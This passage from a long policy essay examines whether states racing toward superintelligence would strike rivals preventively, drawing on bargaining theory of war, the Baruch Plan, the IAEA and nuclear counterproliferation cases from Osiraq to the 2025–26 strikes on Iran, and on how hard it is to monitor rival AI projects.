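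Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommend that countries first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher would like it to lead to a halt, possibly for decades. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under both mutual sabotage and an American national project. These ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt, and the low rating depends on countries reaching an agreement without a crisis first.

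*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

A treaty would need to limit both chips and research. Suppose it capped each training run at 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 1,000 chips would reach the cap in about a month. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they halved the requirement every year, after five years a run at the cap would be as good as one 32 times larger today. A limit on chips alone would therefore become weaker every year, but adding a limit on research would mean policing ideas.

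Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, are pessimistic about broad treaties. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose valuable secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring that it run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep their access to markets. The cartel could make AI-enabled weapons easier to monitor, but it would not help much if the system rivals feared was a civilian company's superintelligence.

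In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and that faster and more open development could be safer. If she is right, any agreement to slow development would have to give states enough information about their rivals' progress to offset the danger of a longer wait.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

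The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. A group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes. A country could run an enrichment plant for peaceful purposes and then switch to making bombs. The group wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

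Oppenheimer's group also wanted to spread these plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones first, then settle the details of inspection. It also refused to give up its veto.

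The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. The Soviet Union also expected America's friends to outvote it in any body without a veto.

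Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union acted as if it expected the negotiations to succeed. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the talks were under way. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then stalled. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any agreement that left him without a bomb.

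The draft AI treaty resembles the Baruch Plan in banning the dangerous activity rather than trusting countries to pursue it peacefully. It faces the same sequencing problem, since the United States would want to keep its lead until it could verify China's compliance, and China would hesitate to stop while it was behind. However, a halt would benefit China by freezing a gap that might otherwise become overwhelming.

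### What the International Atomic Energy Agency needed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had a much more modest task. Countries kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors checked that nobody was diverting material to weapons. The agency gained broad authority only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and countries without nuclear weapons began to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

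Nuclear verification needed something inspectors could count. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, and use records, seals and cameras to check that such amounts have not gone missing.

Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons also needed countries to have reasons to cooperate. They gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and many had an American or Soviet ally to protect them. The two superpowers agreed on very little, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and both pressed their allies not to build one.

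Even then, the agency could miss what a country did not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement that gave inspectors access to more places, though countries could choose whether to sign it.

An AI treaty could copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections and its offer of civilian benefits. Inspectors would monitor chips instead of plutonium, although it is less clear whether they could tell what the chips were doing. The larger difference is political, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries, including both superpowers, keep their nuclear weapons, while a halt to advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves. This makes the IAEA's record less encouraging than it first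 appears.

### Would the assurances hold?

The commitment problem affects every version of this approach. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but he sees promises as a foundation for other measures, such as inspections.

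A broken promise is also less dangerous to a country that can survive it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but they limited their missiles and missile defences in 1972, when each could retaliate against the other. This suggests that resilience may have to come before an ambitious agreement. It also means that American resilience is not enough, because strengthening American data centres does nothing to make China feel secure. A Chinese nuclear force that could clearly survive an American attack would do so. Few American politicians would welcome such a force, even though it might make an attack on American data centres less likely.

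The *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that resilience may only postpone defeat if AI systems improve themselves fast enough. Backup data centres are no use against a rival whose weapons are decades ahead. Mazarr replies that he expects gradual progress, and a July 2026 RAND paper adds that countries that handle AI's risks well could gain an advantage even if they do not win the initial race. Neither reply works in a very fast intelligence explosion. A trailing state would then have to rely on its nuclear weapons, and the main support for restraint would be Fearon's argument that these weapons would still deter a superior AI power.

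### Would force come back?

Somebody would have to enforce a treaty. Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, describes the signatories as a "defensive military coalition" and compares them to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent shared threat. If a country outside the coalition began building superintelligence, the members might eventually bomb its data centres, which sounds a lot like MAIM.

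Under MAIM, though, each country decides for itself when its rival has gone too far, whereas the coalition would act on rules published in advance, after inspectors had found a violation. A country could stay safe by following the same rules as everyone else. If the United States and China were both members, they could also do a great deal to enforce the rules without bombs, because they and their allies control most of the supply of advanced chips.

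Rules and inspections do not guarantee that a state will refrain from attacking a rival. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day, although Israel had its own reasons and had prepared the attack long before.

The hardest case would be a nuclear-armed country that refused to join or broke the rules. The coalition could cut off Russia's chips, for example, but it could not safely bomb Russian data centres. Wildeford and Delaney describe a negotiated slowdown as one way for the United States to avoid a war with China over AI. The same reasoning would apply to a coalition facing Russia. Russia might demand a large share of AI's benefits, or firm security guarantees, in return for staying out of the race.

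## When states attack before a rival grows stronger: theory and the nuclear record

A race for superintelligence is safe for the leader only if its rivals accept falling behind. MAIM depends on the possibility that they won't. Political scientists have a theory of when a state attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger, and governments have faced a similar choice many times since the 1940s, whenever an enemy was getting close to a nuclear weapon.

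### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to settle on terms close to the war's likely outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why they sometimes fail to. James Fearon also expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring a state with superior AI.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. A can expect 60 from a war and B can expect 20, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 60 and 80. The attacker's expected gain is therefore not enough to explain a war, because a deal could have given it more.

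Fearon found two convincing reasons why states miss these deals. One is that each government has private information about its weapons and its willingness to fight, and a reason to exaggerate both. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, it will want at least 80. But B knows that A could be bluffing and may offer only 65. A could prove its claim by revealing the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it.

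The other reason is the commitment problem. Even when both states know exactly how strong each is, a deal made today may not survive a change in their strength. Fearon considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, a weaker explanation for war. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these disputes are commitment problems too. Two princes could draw lots for a throne if each trusted the other to accept losing.

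### How a shift of power can cause a war

Commitment problems are worst when one state is quickly overtaking another. The rising state wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it promises to be reasonable later. The declining state would like to believe this, but it knows that its rival will be able to demand much more in a few years. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion.

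Suppose the declining state would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and p₂ if it fought later. Today's stake is worth 1, the future is worth w, and a war costs the declining state c. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The declining state does better by attacking now if:

p₁(1 + w) − c > 1 + max(wp₂ − c, 0)

The left side is what the declining state can expect from a war now, and the right side is the most it can get from peace. The rising state can hand over all of today's stake, which is worth 1. Later it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, or nothing if fighting would no longer be worthwhile.

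The table assumes that the declining state has an even chance of winning now. Each row after the first changes only what it mentions.

| Situation | Attack now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ = 0.05, w = 9, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| War costs more (c = 5) | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| The decline is slight (p₂ = 0.45) | 4 | 4.05 | Wait |
| Victory delays the rival and saves only 2 of the 9 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
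| War costs more and the future is worth more (c = 5, w = 99) | 45 | 1 | Attack |

In the first row, the state goes to war with only an even chance of winning because it would have almost no chance later. If its decline will be slight, the state has no reason to fight, since it can still bargain with some strength afterwards. It also has no reason to fight if an attack would only buy time, unless the attack would bring few losses and is very likely to succeed.

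The risk of nuclear retaliation raises c, the expected cost of war. Suppose an ordinary war would cost 1 and nuclear retaliation would cost another 100. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 3 per cent when w = 9, or below 48 per cent when w = 99. A government will therefore run a much greater risk of nuclear war if it thinks its whole future depends on the outcome than if it is fighting over something limited.

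In Powell's model, war destroys a share d of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. That fall must exceed about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. A state that starts with even odds can lose at most 50 points, so it would never attack if war would destroy more than a third of the prize.

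War is less likely in Powell's version partly because the declining state makes the offers. If there is peace, it keeps the part of the prize that war would have destroyed, whereas Fearon's rising state can take that part too. Whether a declining state attacks can therefore depend as much on how much a victor would leave the loser as on how strong the victor will be.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks. If striking first gives a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating hands that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. It also explains disputes over territory such as the Golan Heights, where giving up the land makes the next demand harder to resist.

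Fearon mentions that a rising state can avert a preventive attack by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength, so that it never becomes as threatening as its rival fears. European powers did something like this when they compensated each other for territorial gains. This works only if the state can give up the source of its strength and its rival can see it do so.

### When a rival may be arming in secret

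Economic growth shifts power slowly, and states can do little to hide it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build up military strength. They argue that if rivals could see every such decision, the threat of preventive war would deter the build-up and peace would hold. A state that can arm secretly may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

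The first row of the table shows how little evidence might be enough to prompt an attack. If the rival is secretly arming, waiting is worth 1. If it is not, the odds stay even and waiting is worth 4.5. Attacking is worth 4 in both cases, so the worried state attacks if it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is more than one in seven, and most of the countries it attacked on that basis could be innocent.

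The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the best-known example. The United States feared weapons programmes that inspectors later found Iraq had abandoned. David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that their argument depends on the costs and effectiveness of war as well as on uncertainty.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence. States can use satellites to count a rival's tanks and estimate the size of its data centres, but not to see which algorithms are running inside, and companies may start keeping their best models to themselves. The commitment problem is worse, because other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, but by definition they could not punish one with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence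 alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage.

Readers of the article disagreed. One who had spent some time studying the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably defeat a nuclear deterrent. Another expected rivals to see superintelligence as a useful commercial product that armies would adopt gradually, as they did computers. The theory explains what a state would do if it expected p₂ to collapse, but it gives no reason to expect AI to cause such a collapse.

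Delaney hopes that more openness about AI would make war less likely, but accepts that it could also alarm a rival that had not realised how far behind it was. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests another problem. In their model, openness prevents war because the worried state can credibly threaten to attack if it sees its rival arming, and that threat is much less credible if the rival already has nuclear weapons. Delaney also suggests better lie detection, or a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country subdue others. Either would address the commitment problem directly, but a frightened rival would have to be sure that it worked.

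### Programmes that the United States left alone

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen times after 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Governments seriously considered many more attacks than they carried out. The table lists the main cases outside the world wars and the Iran-Iraq War.

| Years | State considering an attack | Target | Was the target nuclear-armed? | What happened |
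|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | United States | Soviet Union | No | No attack |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet missiles in Cuba | Yes | Blockade, then a deal |
| 1963–64 | United States | China | No | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Air raid |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | No, but getting close | No attack |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Probably not | A deal |
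| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | Air raid |
| About 2007–10 | United States and Israel | Iran | No | Cyber sabotage |
| 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States | Iran | No | Air strikes |

The United States had the clearest opportunity in the late 1940s, when it alone had the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. But American planners doubted that they could win quickly. A military study in May 1949 estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people without forcing the Soviet Union to surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe.

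They also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it came that August. Some officials continued to argue for war after the test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting one to "compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the speech. President Truman then told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war. By then his advisers had concluded that such a war would probably not be decisive and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

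President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would be much more aggressive. His officials considered dropping small nuclear weapons on Chinese nuclear sites or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy ask Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate an American attack, but Khrushchev was not interested.

A State Department study the next year found that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify a war. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so a raid might well have hit the wrong buildings.

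In the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, the US defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war to stop it. But an American general warned that a raid would lead the North to invade the South. The United States and North Korea reached a deal, which lasted until 2002. North Korea thus deterred an attack largely without nuclear weapons.

### Two crises with nuclear-armed rivals

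In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, but few Soviet missiles could reach America from Soviet territory. The missiles in Cuba could, and some would be ready within days.

Most of Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba. The air force general who would have led the raid told Kennedy that it might destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles but was not certain to destroy them all. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead. After almost a week of public confrontation, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

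An attack would have been more dangerous than Kennedy knew. Soviet forces in Cuba already had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion.

The Cuban missile crisis illustrates Fearon's solution. The new Soviet strength came from a few dozen large missiles, which ships could carry home on open decks where Americans could photograph them. The pressure to attack was also lower than it first seemed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the missiles barely changed the military balance, because the United States could retaliate massively whether they stayed or not.

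Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb less than five years before and had only a small arsenal, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. Chinese leaders were alarmed enough to leave Beijing in October.

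Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating, which it soon did. The Soviets had several reasons to hold back. A surviving Chinese bomb might have hit a Soviet city, a war with a country of 800 million people could have gone on for years, and the United States made clear that it disapproved. China's few weapons probably helped to deter an attack, but the case doesn't show that so few would have been enough to protect a smaller country.

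### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. The Government of Israel's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target. Israel had already tried diplomacy and sabotage, and in 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts in a French factory. Iran, at war with Iraq, had bombed Osiraq in September 1980 but done little damage.

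Israel timed the raid to come before the reactor started operating. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said the reactor would become "hot" that July or September, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactivity over Baghdad, Time's *Attack* reported. An American physicist who later inspected the ruins disputed this. Begin also faced an election on 30 June and feared that his opponent would not attack. Israeli planners chose a Sunday because they expected the foreign staff to be away. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

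Israel attacked a similar target in Syria in September 2007, an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea was helping to build. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the American air force could easily do so, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself, and did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018. Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site and never rebuilt the reactor.

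The attacker had little to lose in either raid, and both were likely to succeed because each programme depended on a single building. If the state in the earlier example has a 95 per cent chance of success and loses only 0.5 by fighting, even a raid that saves 2 of the 9 is worth 2.35, compared with 1 for waiting.

### Did the raid on Iraq work?

Ehud Barak, who later became Israel's prime minister, estimated that the Osiraq raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that it did not delay the bomb substantially. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists thought 2, French experts 4, and Israeli experts 8.

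Iraq would also have had to take the plutonium without anyone noticing. Reiter calculates that getting enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods, in a building where French technicians worked every day. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched from making plutonium to enriching uranium, out of the inspectors' sight.

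Jeremy Tamsett argues that the raid did delay Iraq, mainly by forcing it to switch to enriching uranium, which was harder. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter considers Tamsett's the best-argued case for a delay, but replies that by then Iraq had not learned to build the rest of the weapon either, so a working reactor would not have given it a bomb.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to make nuclear weapons. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1979, relying on a memoir by the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza. Others who knew the programme have questioned Hamza's honesty.

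Israel probably gained some time from the raid but then faced a more determined enemy. Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed, not the raid, ended the Iraqi programme.

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids caused only modest delays to the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because many bombs missed and attackers often did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused a delay came long before the target was close to a bomb. An attack is also hardest to justify at that stage, because the threat is still distant and the attacker has the least evidence of it.

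### Iran: sabotage, then bombing

Iran's enrichment programme was larger and more dispersed than Iraq's or Syria's. The United States and Israel first attacked it with the Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility. The worm made centrifuges at the Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it ruined about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

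American officials reportedly hoped that Stuxnet would also persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Sabotage was attractive because it killed nobody and was easy to deny, so it carried little risk. But it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only perhaps a year, and the Iranians learned to look for such attacks.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested. Their reasons were that Israel and Iran had never fought directly, that Iran's sites were scattered and partly secret, and that Iranian scientists could rebuild them. The first reason disappeared in 2024, and by October the two countries were in a cycle of attack and counter-attack (Messmer, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, 2024).

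Attacking Iran had also become less risky. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and had damaged Iran's air defences. Meanwhile, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and gave notice before firing at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

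President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, so Israel and the United States knew less than before about how close Iran was to a bomb. Debs and Monteiro expect attacks based on weak evidence in this situation.

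On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing its nuclear programme. This time they also targeted Iran's missiles, navy and government, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran attacked Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Fuhrmann had identified the closure of the strait as a risk more than a decade earlier.

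The second attack came only eight months after the first. If a strike destroys equipment but leaves the target's scientists, uranium and reasons for wanting a bomb, the attacker soon has to decide whether to strike again. It may then conclude that only a much larger war will solve the problem.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They included only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation appeared to make little difference.

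Individual cases suggest that both can matter. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because India feared condemnation. High military costs helped deter the United States from attacking China and North Korea. The conflict is partly one of method, because Fuhrmann and Kreps count a seriously considered attack alongside a real one. A government that plans a raid and then drops it for fear of retaliation therefore still appears in their data as willing to strike.

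Their finding also doesn't cover nuclear retaliation, since none of the targets could carry it out. States have considered preventive attacks on countries with nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did in 1969, but none has carried one out against an arsenal it knew to exist. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1991, and Ukraine raided Russia's nuclear bombers in 2025, but both attacks took place during wars already under way, and neither could have disarmed the target.

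This pattern supports the view that nuclear weapons make c too high, but there are few cases. Nuclear-armed states also tend to have large armies or powerful allies, which would make c high even without nuclear weapons. And most of the attackers were much stronger than their targets, whereas a state trailing in AI would be attacking a stronger rival.

Nuclear-armed states have also hardly ever expected a rival's project to make their own weapons useless. The closest case is probably the Strategic Defense Initiative, the space-based missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might use such a shield to attack them without suffering retaliation. They tried to negotiate limits on the project rather than attack American laboratories. Their scientists advised them that decoys and extra missiles could defeat the shield for far less than it would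 cost the Americans to build. The shield would have taken decades to complete, so Soviet leaders had plenty of time to find out whether the scientists were right.

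## Could a rival see superintelligence coming, and would a strike stop it?

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence may have only months to judge how close the rival is and how long an attack would delay it. Soviet leaders could study Reagan's missile shield for years before deciding how much to fear it.

### What a bomb programme gives away

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to make a physical material in an amount set by physics. Turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. The basic centrifuges that Iran first installed each do a little under one unit a year, so a country would need about 6,000 of them running for a year, or 12,000 for six months. An analyst who can count the centrifuges can estimate how soon the country could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

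Inspectors can also check what the centrifuges produce without learning how they work. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. An inspector can wipe a pipe with a cloth, and the dust it picks up is enough to show the difference. In early 2023 the IAEA reported finding particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent.

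A nuclear test is the clearest sign that a country has the bomb. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the air, as Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* recounts. But a test comes too late to prevent the bomb, and outsiders have often misread the earlier signs, as the CIA did with the Soviet Union and inspectors did in Iraq. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before revealing in 1993 that they had existed.

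### What an AI project gives away

Outsiders can see or estimate the buildings, electricity and chips that a large AI project needs. But chips are a much less reliable sign of danger than uranium.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Physics fixes it | It falls as methods improve |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Easy, by renting computing over the internet |
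| Ordinary uses | Mainly reactor fuel | Search engines, medicine, banking and much else |
| Signs of a forbidden use | Enrichment level, missing material | Few outside the building |

Chips are also harder to count than nuclear material. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low estimate, whereas nuclear inspectors worry about a missing 8 kilograms of plutonium. The nuclear comparison is more apt for terrorists, who would have to buy thousands of chips in a market that governments can watch, than for China, which already has about two million H100-equivalents.

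Even a good count of a rival's chips might not reveal much about how advanced its models are. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many took far fewer, and the models below that threshold included some that advanced the frontier. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ calculations in about two days. Huawei's complex at Horinger, with an eighteenth of the compute, would need about five weeks.

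The computing used for a single training run doesn't include the experiments that lead up to it, which can use far more. Still, China clearly has enough chips for a run of that size. It may lack the methods that make such a run worth doing, but satellite images can't show whether it has them.

Companies also keep their best models to themselves for months. Kaplan's figures, published on 4 December, include three Anthropic models from August, September and November that the company had not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model was significantly more capable than Anthropic's best public one. Cotra and Denain date the bend in OpenAI's loss curve to February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the data until late November, so for nine months outsiders without spies had to guess at the change from its products. Chinese intelligence may have known sooner, since security at these companies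 has been so poor, but nobody outside it knows whether it did.

### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM depends on each country seeing what the other is doing, and that neither can see well enough. He thinks its supporters concentrate too much on chips, computing power and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with far less infrastructure than American companies used for theirs. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

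Arnold has three further worries. A breakthrough could arrive faster than intelligence agencies can recognise it. At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, which gives a foreign agency a lot to watch. And a spy close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal its methods, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft. Either country might also spread false information to appear further behind than it is.

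These problems could lead to two opposite mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the rival is close to superintelligence. An intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when the danger is real and in 10 per cent of the years when it is not. Its alarms would be right only 32 per cent of the time. If the agency waited for a second, independent warning sign with the same error rates, its alarms would be right 81 per cent of the time, but it would miss almost one real danger in five. A rival skilled at deception could also fake or hide both signs at once.

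In the earlier example of a state that may be arming in secret, its rival attacked once it saw more than a one-in-seven chance that the state was doing so. An alarm that is right one time in three would therefore be enough to trigger an attack, although the example left out nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame poor visibility on the race rather than on MAIM. They also answer that rivals would have time to look more closely, since most projections put the period between fully automated AI research and superintelligence at months to years. Governments could prepare for that period by agreeing on chips that report their location and on inspections of data centres by AI systems.

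*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests watching what a developer's scientists are doing, which has worked before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on a bomb because their leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. A company that handed all its research over to AI would have to give its staff different work and move a great deal of compute away from customers, and someone inside would probably notice.

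The disagreement depends heavily on speed. If the dangerous period lasts a year, and a rival needs three months to notice and three more to decide, it has six months left to act. If the period lasts three weeks, the rival will probably learn of it only after it has ended.

The time available could also shrink as chips accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, so if the deal collapsed then, an explosion that would once have taken a year could be over in two weeks, which would make Arnold's objection very hard to answer.

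### Where a threshold could lie

Even a country that could see all of a rival's AI work would need to know which development should alarm it. Hendrycks's preferred warning sign is fully automated AI research. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks this is about the last point at which a rival could react. He compares the problem to nuclear breakout because very little separates an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, from using it to create a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

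A developer could also cross the line gradually. If AI does 60 per cent of a company's research this year, 75 per cent next year and 90 per cent the year after, no single step looks like a reason for war.

If the line is drawn earlier, at models that can automate AI research, it would be hard to tell when a rival had crossed it. Abecassis points out that even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. A model that programs better will usually also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that, and engineers can keep improving it after training. A foreign government would have to judge this through spies who may not understand what they overhear.

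He also finds MAIM's argument circular. A state is supposed to win the right to inspect its rival's projects by threatening to sabotage them, but without inspections it cannot tell which projects to threaten.

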